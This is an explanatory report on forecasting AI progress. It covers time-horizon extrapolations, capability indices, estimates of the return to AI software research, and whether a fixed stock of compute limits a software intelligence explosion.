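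In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an automated coder from three years to one. This removes about 1.58 doublings (log2(3)), which at four months per doubling brings the automated coder forward by 6.3 months. His median moved by more than that, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the update gives other reasons for the change, including METR's revised measurements.

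The time the cut saves depends on how fast time horizons are growing by then. If slower compute growth has lengthened each doubling to eight months, the cut saves almost 13 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, as in the faster case of AI 2027's model, and a one-year horizon is ten doublings away, the cut saves only about two months.

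METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) makes the related point that long extrapolations depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting level. OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, about eight doublings short of one month. At the past rate of 218 days per doubling, reaching one month would take 4.8 years. If o1's true time horizon were half as long, that date would be seven months later, whereas halving the doubling time would make it 2.4 years earlier.

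The level needed for automation is still a matter of judgement. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo argues that an automated coder does not need to handle every long task from the start. It only needs to improve fast enough that its time horizon stays ahead of the tasks it has to do next. His co-author Eli Lifland writes that he does not fully understand this argument. He thinks the largest source of difference between their overall forecasts is their intuitions about how quickly coding agents will improve.

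METR's measurements of today's AI time horizons stop far short of the level needed for automation. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is seven doublings beyond a 16-hour time horizon. Kokotajlo's old requirement of three years is about 8.6 doublings beyond it. At four months per doubling, lowering the requirement to one year saves about six months, but reaching one year still takes 28 months. No one can currently check whether the trend will hold for that long, or whether AI with a one-year time horizon could replace a coding staff.

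### From compute to capability scores

METR's tasks mostly involve software, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many kinds of benchmark. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. They give each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = σ(α · (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The values used are those that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

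Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI to estimate how capability responds to compute. They fit a straight line to many models' ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 ECI points, and a tenfold increase with a gain of about 15.

They define capability as e raised to the ECI, which turns this slope into an elasticity. One per cent more compute adds about 0.065 ECI points and so raises capability by about 6.5 per cent. The size of this elasticity depends on the scale they chose. If they had defined capability as e raised to a tenth of the ECI, the elasticity would be 0.65 for the same models. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration would not change, because the response of research effort to capability would become ten times larger.

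The slope may also include gains that came from better algorithms rather than more compute. Newer models tend to have more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted to models from different years can mix the two effects. Ho and colleagues try to avoid this by comparing models trained with the same algorithms and data. On their own scale, which differs from the ECI's, three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave slopes of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.20. Each family had only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why one slope was so much lower.

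The highest of those slopes is 1.7 times the lowest. If 6.5 were too high by the same factor, the true elasticity would be about 3.9. With a return to research of 1, acceleration would then sustain itself only if each extra ECI point raised research effort by 26 per cent instead of 15.

Cunningham and colleagues also assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute does. They acknowledge evidence that new algorithms help more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, a slope measured for compute may be wrong for algorithms.

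Even a precise slope would show only how many points a model gains from more compute, not how many points it needs to do a given job. Ho and colleagues say that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only some economically useful tasks, probably with a bias towards mathematics and reasoning. A single score also hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

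Suppose ten times the compute raises a model's ECI by 15 points. That might be enough to automate most of the work of someone who solves well-defined technical problems. It might do little for an account manager who has to remember what a client wanted six months ago, because few benchmarks test that kind of memory. Ho and colleagues found that the ECI correlates closely with METR's time horizon, but METR's tasks are also mostly self-contained, so translating the ECI into a time horizon doesn't solve the problem.

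To find the level needed for automation, researchers would have to compare models' scores with the share of real work that employers can hand over to the models. Cunningham and colleagues ask for similar data, which would link the use of AI on particular tasks to firms' output and show how the effect grows as models improve.

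## Returns to research on AI software

The return to research, r, links research effort to algorithmic efficiency. With an r of 1.2, efficiency doubles 1.2 times for each doubling of effort. This makes r part of the feedback loop in which AI helps with AI research, whereas faster growth in chips brings automation closer with or without that help. Modellers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it from two growth rates, both of which are uncertain.

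### From the growth law to a ratio

In the Jones law, r is λ/β: the elasticity of progress with respect to research effort, divided by the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If R is research effort and g_A is the growth rate of efficiency, the law is:

g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Four steps turn λ/β into something measurable:

1. Take natural logarithms of both sides: ln g_A = ln δ + λ · ln R − β · ln A.
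2. Differentiate with respect to time. The constant δ drops out, ln R changes at the growth rate of effort, g_R, and ln A changes at g_A. The growth rate of g_A itself is therefore λ · g_R − β · g_A.
3. On a steady growth path g_A is constant, so this expression is zero and β · g_A = λ · g_R.
4. Divide both sides by β · g_R: g_A/g_R = λ/β = r.

The growth rates here are natural logarithms of annual growth factors. If efficiency triples and effort grows 2.3-fold each year, r is ln 3/ln 2.3, or about 1.3.

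Different values of λ and β can give the same ratio, r. For example, r is 1.2 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, and also when λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency takes 7 per cent less time than the last with the first pair of values, but only 3 per cent less with the second. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but the pace of progress also depends on the size of λ and β.

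The letter r has different meanings in different papers. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the growth law after he replaces research labour with C · A. Progress is faster than exponential when that power exceeds 1, which happens when λ exceeds β. The threshold is therefore 1 whether r means 1 + λ − β or λ/β, provided AI labour grows in proportion to efficiency.

| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β |
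|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.7 |

The two numbers differ away from the threshold. Someone who used the 2 from the first row as the power in Ord's equation would calculate that efficiency becomes infinite in a quarter of the correct time, given the same initial growth rate.

Forethought uses a third definition of r, λα/β, where α is the share of research input that comes from cognitive labour rather than compute for experiments. Its median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, so its r of 1.2 corresponds to a λ/β of 2.4.

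### How fast algorithms improve

The best-known estimate of the numerator comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how much less compute later models needed in pretraining, the main training run, to predict text equally well. According to Tadepalli, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, so efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year. Later papers often round this to threefold.

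That figure leaves out what companies do after pretraining, such as fine-tuning. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates for all the software methods together. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year, while Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates about tenfold.

Tadepalli also uses *The price of progress* (2025), in which Hans Gundlach and others estimate the efficiency of running AI from the prices of openly available models. They track the fall in the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions and remove the part due to better hardware.

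| Measure | Growth of efficiency per year | 95 per cent interval | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of language models | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 231 models, 2012 to 2023 |
| Training for image classification | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 | Performance on the ImageNet benchmark |
| Running language models | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 (90 per cent) | Prices of open models, 2024 to 2025 |
| Entire stack, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 2 to 37 | Time-horizon study by Whitfill and colleagues |
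| Entire stack, 2026 estimate | 10 times | – | Estimate by Ho |

Using raw prices as the numerator would give a much higher figure, but it would count other changes as algorithmic progress. The price of reaching a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Some of that fall can come from changes in hardware and profit margins, or from companies using more compute in training to make a model cheaper to run.

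### How fast research effort grows

Research effort combines human researchers, compute for experiments and inference compute that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

L stands for staff, E for experimental compute and K for inference compute, and each S is a share of spending. Using these shares as weights assumes that a company gets the most research it can for its money. Such a company shifts spending toward whichever input adds the most research per dollar until it can gain nothing more by shifting, and each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. If a company misjudges its inputs, its shares reflect its beliefs about them instead.

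The best data are on staff numbers. Total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, though that count includes sales and office staff. For experimental compute, modellers mostly rely on the growth of all chips, about 3.3-fold a year. An Epoch AI estimate suggests that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

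Tadepalli takes an estimate of growth in research effort from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). It gives staff a weight of one-third and compute a weight of two-thirds. The natural logarithm of staff grows by 0.85 a year and that of compute by 1.3, so the weighted average is 1.15, and effort grows about 3.2-fold a year.

That average omits inference compute, and the omission matters more each month. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 9.2 per year. If staff, experimental compute and efficiency all triple each year, and inference averages just 2 per cent of research spending, including inference raises g_R from 1.10 to 1.26 and lowers the calculated r from 1 to 0.87.

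One could instead start from growth in total research spending and subtract input price growth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that no existing price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages do not.

The next table divides three estimates of efficiency growth by three measures of effort. The last column uses research and engineering staff across the whole sector, whose number has grown by only about 23 per cent a year.

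| Growth of efficiency | r, using staff at leading companies | r, using staff and experimental compute | r, using staff across the sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times a year | 1.2 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 3.5 times a year | 1.5 | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| 10 times a year | 2.7 | 2.0 | 11.1 |

The correct column depends on where useful ideas come from. If leading companies rely heavily on methods from universities and smaller firms, research effort has grown more slowly than the companies' own hiring suggests, and the true r is higher than the estimate in the first column. Including compute lowers the estimate.

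### Published estimates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare ways of estimating r, from the simple ratio of growth rates to statistical models that allow for random jumps. One of their cases is the open-source chess program Stockfish between 2013 and 2024. A chess program's playing strength is easy to measure, so researchers can work out how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Still, the record is uneven, with a large jump in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

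| Source | Central estimate of r | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson | – | 1 to 4 | Efficiency growth in several fields, divided by growth of inputs |
| Forethought (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
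| Cunningham and colleagues | 1 | – | Threefold growth of both efficiency and effort |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mostly the efficiency of running AI |

Eth and Davidson's range comes from Forethought's earlier paper on software intelligence explosions. Tadepalli calculated the chess range from the published standard error of 0.15. Most of the ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would accelerate.

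The estimates also measure different things. Davidson and Houlden began with an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training also makes AI more capable, which they judge worth twice the efficiency gain alone | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
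| Researchers could no longer exploit new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns will worsen before AI automates research | 1.2 |

Their final r of 1.2 is therefore close to the original 1.4 only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. For the first adjustment, they chose a factor of 2, based on evidence for about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other adjustments change r by the same proportions as before, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of 1.0 and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5.

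The fourth adjustment multiplies r by 9/16, because OpenAI found that efficiency on ImageNet doubled every 16 months at a fixed level of performance, whereas Epoch AI found a doubling time of nine months. Forethought acknowledges that OpenAI's method doesn't truly hold hardware fixed, since reaching the same performance takes less hardware over time. Other differences between the two studies may also explain part of the gap.

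### Why the ratio can mislead

Researchers rarely observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much AI has improved, subtract the part they attribute to training compute, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Any error in the part attributed to compute therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Economists measure productivity the same way, as the growth left over after they account for labour and capital.

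Suppose capabilities have improved as much as a 15-fold annual increase in effective compute would imply. If training compute grew fivefold, algorithms account for the remaining factor of three. Epoch AI's interval for compute growth runs from fourfold to sixfold, which would put algorithmic progress between 3.75-fold and 2.5-fold. This uncertainty alone makes r range from about 1.5 to 1.1 when staff at leading companies is the denominator. Compute figures since 2024 are even less reliable.

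The leftover also includes better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better data. Filtering poor text out of a training set may help only once, so the historical rate of progress could overstate the rate researchers can sustain.

Effort is no easier to measure. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of whether ideas are getting harder to find, but dropped it because they could not build a data series on research effort that covered generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a model that includes a measure of effort should fit the data better than one in which effort has no effect (λ = 0). They find that often no available measure passes this test. An estimate of r can then look precise even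 though the data do not show that the chosen measure of effort matters.

The steady-path assumption causes a different problem, which would be worst when policymakers most need a good estimate. For example, if λ and β are both 0.5, the true r is 1. Efficiency and effort might both have been growing threefold a year when AI starts contributing and effort suddenly grows ninefold a year. Efficiency growth would take time to catch up.

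| Time since effort began growing faster | Efficiency growth per year | Measured ratio | True r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 times | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 year | 5.2 times | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 years | 7.2 times | 0.90 | 1 |

An analyst who divided one growth rate by the other would at first conclude that returns had collapsed. Counting only human staff could cause the opposite error, because AI's contribution would then appear as unexplained efficiency growth and inflate r.

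The two growth rates should cover the same years, even before any acceleration. Tadepalli concedes that his do not. He measures staff growth mostly from late 2022, while his main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

### Algorithms that need scale

A more basic difficulty is that the gain from a new algorithm may depend on how much compute it runs on. In *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and others retrained older network designs with and without individual innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit grows with scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 that does not depend on scale. Tadepalli calculates that this remainder equals growth of about 9 per cent a year.

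Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same work as showing progress of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With staff at leading companies as the denominator, r is about 0.5 at small scale and 1.1 at the frontier.

The usual model multiplies the two inputs, so capability is A · T, where T is training compute. To show what can go wrong, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative:

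capability = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone adds compute.

| A | T | Capability if A · T | Capability if min(A, T) · T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
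| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Algorithms improve by a total of 100-fold over the third and fourth rows, but capability doesn't change. In the last row, ten times the compute raises capability 100-fold because the better algorithms now have enough compute.

This world could look like one with high returns to research. Suppose A is already larger than T, so capability grows only when training compute does. If compute grows fivefold a year, capability grows 25-fold. A researcher who assumed the usual model would divide by compute growth and report fivefold algorithmic progress a year. Measuring research input by staff at leading companies would then give an r of about 1.9.

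Nobody claims that AI development is this extreme. Companies may have developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have more compute each year. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for methods that work well on it, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement might still be possible on fixed compute, though researchers would have to change what they look for. The historical record can't show how well they would succeed, because leading companies have never had to try. Estimating efficiency at several fixed scales each year would at least separate the gains that need growing compute from the rest.

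### Efficiency without capability

All these calculations treat AI research as one activity that AI does more or less efficiently. Tadepalli separates the efficiency of running AI from its capability, the share of research tasks it can do, and defines a return for each. In his model, progress accelerates on fixed compute and staff only if both returns exceed 1.

If only efficiency improves quickly, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but progress is limited by how fast humans do the rest. If only capability improves quickly, companies have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

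Tadepalli gets an efficiency return of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86. The 0.92 is a weighted average in which the estimate from prices gets half the weight and the pretraining, image-classification and scale-independent estimates get a sixth each. The scale-independent estimate is only 0.09 a year. Leaving it out and rescaling the other weights would raise the return to about 1.26, while using it alone would lower the return to 0.1.

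The capability return takes more steps:

1. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year.
2. Software accounts for an estimated 46 per cent of that growth, and more compute for the rest.
3. In METR's tasks, each doubling of the time horizon takes in about 60 per cent of the remaining hours of human work, so the human share shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows.
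4. Dividing by staff growth and adjusting for how far unautomated tasks hold up the others gives a return of 3.45.

The third step depends on just 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the 1.31 drops to 0.52 and the return drops to about 1.4. METR's tasks may also differ from the work of an AI company, where one project can last months.

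In Tadepalli's simulations, 56 per cent of runs have an efficiency return above 1, 85 per cent have a capability return above 1, and 49 per cent have both. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an intelligence explosion. He puts more weight on the ranking of inputs. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

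That ranking depends partly on what the model includes. The model omits compute for experiments, which could rank high if included. It also treats AI that surpasses the best human at a task as just more efficient at it, so it can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. But efficiency growth is the numerator in every estimate of r above, so measuring it better would also help users of the simpler models.

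### How far software can improve

Even a high r cannot last if software is close to its limits. Forethought estimates how much software can still improve by comparing AI with human learning. It puts the brain's computation at 10^15 FLOP a second, so 30 years of learning, about 10^9 seconds, takes 10^24 FLOP. If the first AI able to automate AI research needs 10^28 FLOP of training, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought widens this estimate to between 100 and a million times.

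Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. The largest improvement concerns the amount of data. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections but takes in perhaps 10^9 data points in 30 years, whereas a common rule for language models is 20 data points per connection. If a similar rule held for brains, a system with fewer connections and much more data could match human performance with far less computation. Forethought estimates this gain at a factor of 10 to 100,000, but acknowledges that brains may follow quite different rules.

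Software could improve by a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates research. This estimate relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest documented gain that Forethought cites is only two orders of magnitude. In that case, training efficiency for GPT-2's level of performance rose 100-fold in three years.

The estimate also concerns what AI could achieve with a fixed amount of training compute. Most studies instead measure algorithmic efficiency by the reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and Forethought thinks there is much less room for this kind of improvement. The two limits would be the same if capability depended only on A · T. If gains depend on scale, evidence about one limit is weak evidence about the other.

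In Forethought's model, r declines linearly to zero at the limit, so a starting value of 1.2 falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance, measured in doublings. Acceleration therefore ends after a tenfold improvement if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after about a 460-fold improvement if it is 16. The linear decline is an assumption, and acceleration would last much longer if returns stayed high until software was near its limit.

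Parts of the software can also reach their limits long before the whole does. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. Kernels that already use 50 per cent of the chip's capacity can improve at most twofold.

A similar limit applies if AI can improve only some parts of the training process. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by almost half. Efficiency nearly doubles, then stalls until someone improves the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making trained models run faster, and less with new network designs. They suggest recording which kinds of algorithm AI improves most, since rapid gains in one kind could otherwise be mistaken for the start of a lasting acceleration.

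## Whether AI research can speed up without more compute

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models and comparing the results, which takes compute. If AI supplied unlimited research labour while the stock of chips stayed fixed, ideas might pile up faster than anyone could test them. But more careful thinking might reduce the number of tests needed. A growth law with labour as its only input cannot show which would happen.

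Modellers can include the problem by replacing L with research effort, R, which combines labour with compute for experiments, E. The usual choice is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

R = [s · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight s is compute's share of research spending at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. When σ is 1, the formula becomes R = E^s · L^(1−s).

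### Three values of σ

Suppose E, L and R all start at 1 and s is 0.5. Labour then rises a hundredfold while compute stays fixed.

- If σ is 2, R = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √100)² = 5.5², or about 30.
- If σ is 1, R = √1 × √100 = 10.
- If σ is 0.5, R = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or 1.98.

| Increase in labour | R if σ = 2 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
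| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 times | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | No ceiling | 2 |

If σ is below 1, adding labour alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, which depends heavily on how far below 1 σ is. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The formula above gives 32 with equal weights on labour and compute, but only 7.6 if compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending.

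The worked run of Forethought's model starts with a speed-up of 8, which a ceiling of 30 would allow but a ceiling of 2 would rule out. Starting it with a speed-up of 2 gives 8 doublings of software in the first year instead of 23. Even 8 doublings is too high for a ceiling of 2, because the run lets the growing supply of AI labour keep adding to research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when software progress would accelerate without limit if AI could do all the research labour and compute were fixed. In the notation of the growth law, their conditions are:

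| σ | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − s) · λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

The middle condition is also hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of two-thirds, based on a guess that it makes up 59 to 75 per cent of research spending. With that weight, λ/β has to exceed 3. Their central estimates for computer vision and language models are both below 2, though the top of their range for language models, 3.21, is just above 3.

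Forethought's r of 1.2 already includes a discount of this kind, with labour's share set at one-half. If the share were one-third, r would be 0.8 and progress would slow from the start.

### What wages and chip prices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labour and compute replace each other easily, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. The cost-minimising choice is:

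ln(E/L) = σ · ln(wage/price of compute) + constant

When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, σ is 2 if compute per employee rises a hundredfold and about 0.5 if it triples. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimate σ as the slope of a line fitted to data from different companies and years, after allowing for lasting differences between companies.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. The paper reports 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but these date ranges give only 25. The line has a slope of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. If the two had equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would then raise research effort about 35-fold.

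But companies might have bought more compute per employee for a different reason. As the best models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is not compute but the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models:

number of experiments = x · (research compute/training compute)

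The factor x represents how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If they can learn as much from a run with a thousandth of the compute, x is 1,000.

In this version, experiments became more expensive relative to labour, instead of less. If compute becomes ten times cheaper but the largest training runs use 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs ten times as much as before. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, yet the share of spending that went to wages fell, which suggests that companies could not easily replace experiments with labour. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

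Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods:

| Data or method | σ, with compute as the input | σ, with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
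| Local wages used to correct for outside influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar to the main ones, which is hard to reconcile with the σ estimate of 0.89. That estimate is below 1, though only by about one standard error, so the data do not rule out a σ of 1. The estimate for 2020 onwards is less than one standard error above 1. The finding that compute and labour are strong substitutes therefore depends on the older data and on how one prices compute.

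A σ of 0.89 would in theory prevent an explosion, but with equal weights, research effort could still rise to more than 300 times its starting level. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise it about sevenfold. The near-frontier version implies much less room for speeding up research with fixed compute, since nearly all of its estimates of σ are at or below zero.

Whitfill and Wu see an argument for each version. The version with plain compute has better data. But adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate drastically, and it should not have changed if that version were correct.

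The data also have serious weaknesses. The headcounts include office and product staff, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and the prices depend on guesses about which chips each company used. The research compute series is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong.

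They also note that the data cover only four companies, that the growth of training runs explains much of the variation, and that outside influences may affect both prices and purchases. The formula also treats all labour as equally good. The estimates describe companies that were buying more compute every year, so applying them to a company with a hundred times the labour and no new chips assumes that σ stays constant far outside the data.

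In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and the open question of whether larger training runs require more compute for experiments.

Modellers who need a σ have taken it from other work. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in GATE, and notes that similar models use 0.5 to 0.67, drawing on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the wider economy. His σ describes how easily one research task replaces another, with compute representing AI workers, so it is not evidence about compute for experiments.

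### Small experiments or full-scale ones

The two estimates differ mainly because of a factual question about AI research: can researchers learn what they need from small experiments?

People who expect labour to replace compute point out that better researchers waste fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and try each idea in a small run first. If research compute is a third of training compute, it is too little for one full-scale run but enough for 333 runs at a thousandth of the scale.

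However, a large x does not by itself remove the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed x has no effect on the conditions for an explosion. If AI researchers learned to extrapolate from runs ten times smaller, a fixed stock of chips would support ten times as many useful experiments, but the gain would be one-off. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation for the gains to continue.

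Small runs can also be misleading, because they understate the benefit of methods that help more at larger scale. If most future improvements come from such methods, researchers will still need large runs to find out which of their ideas work.

A related dispute is over how much compute an experiment needs as software improves. If researchers test their ideas on models of a fixed capability, then doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Labour and experiments then grow together, so neither becomes a bottleneck, and the condition for an explosion is λ > β whatever the value of σ.

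Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version excludes this possibility by assuming that companies use better algorithms to make their largest models more capable, not smaller, so an experiment near the frontier takes as much compute as before. Whether better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs may depend on the kind of research. Researchers trying to run an existing model with less compute can test on that model, and each success reduces the compute that later tests need. But researchers looking for a new training method for the next model may need to test it at that model's scale.

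Past trends give some support to the view that labour and compute can easily substitute for each other in AI research. Compute per employee at AI companies has risen steeply. If labour and compute were strong complements, the extra compute should have become nearly useless without many more people to direct it. But this argument is weaker if research progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, because the compute used in each one has also risen steeply.

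Time is a separate limit that the CES formula leaves out. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. So even if σ is high, progress may not speed up as much as research effort does.

### How companies divide their compute

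Budgets show how much compute companies already use for exploration. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared three companies' total R&D compute spending with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
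| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models the companies never released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's figure is less reliable, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes it to media reporting. Epoch AI has only one figure for Anthropic, which covers all R&D compute.

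Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the amount of computation, the hourly price of chips and how fully the companies used them. Hailuo 02 alone accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training compute, and its estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 per cent. This is a lower bound because the total still includes research on those models.

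The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments often leave chips idle while researchers wait or fix errors, so exploration probably accounts for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

These figures suggest that a company short of compute for experiments could gain little by cancelling its final training runs. OpenAI would have had about 11 per cent more compute for experiments in 2024, and MiniMax 29 per cent more. If σ is below 1, the ceiling on research effort would rise by the same percentages, because it is proportional to compute for experiments.

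We can learn much less about σ from the division of spending. A large share for experiments shows that compute matters at the present mix of inputs, but not whether abundant labour could replace it. For example, if compute's share is two-thirds and the amount of compute is fixed, adding labour could raise research effort to at most 1.5 times its present level when σ is 0.5, and 7.6 times when σ is 0.83.

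Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute for each dollar spent on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed 33 cents of research compute for each dollar of training. The 33-cent figure comes from a press report that may have counted many experimental runs as training.

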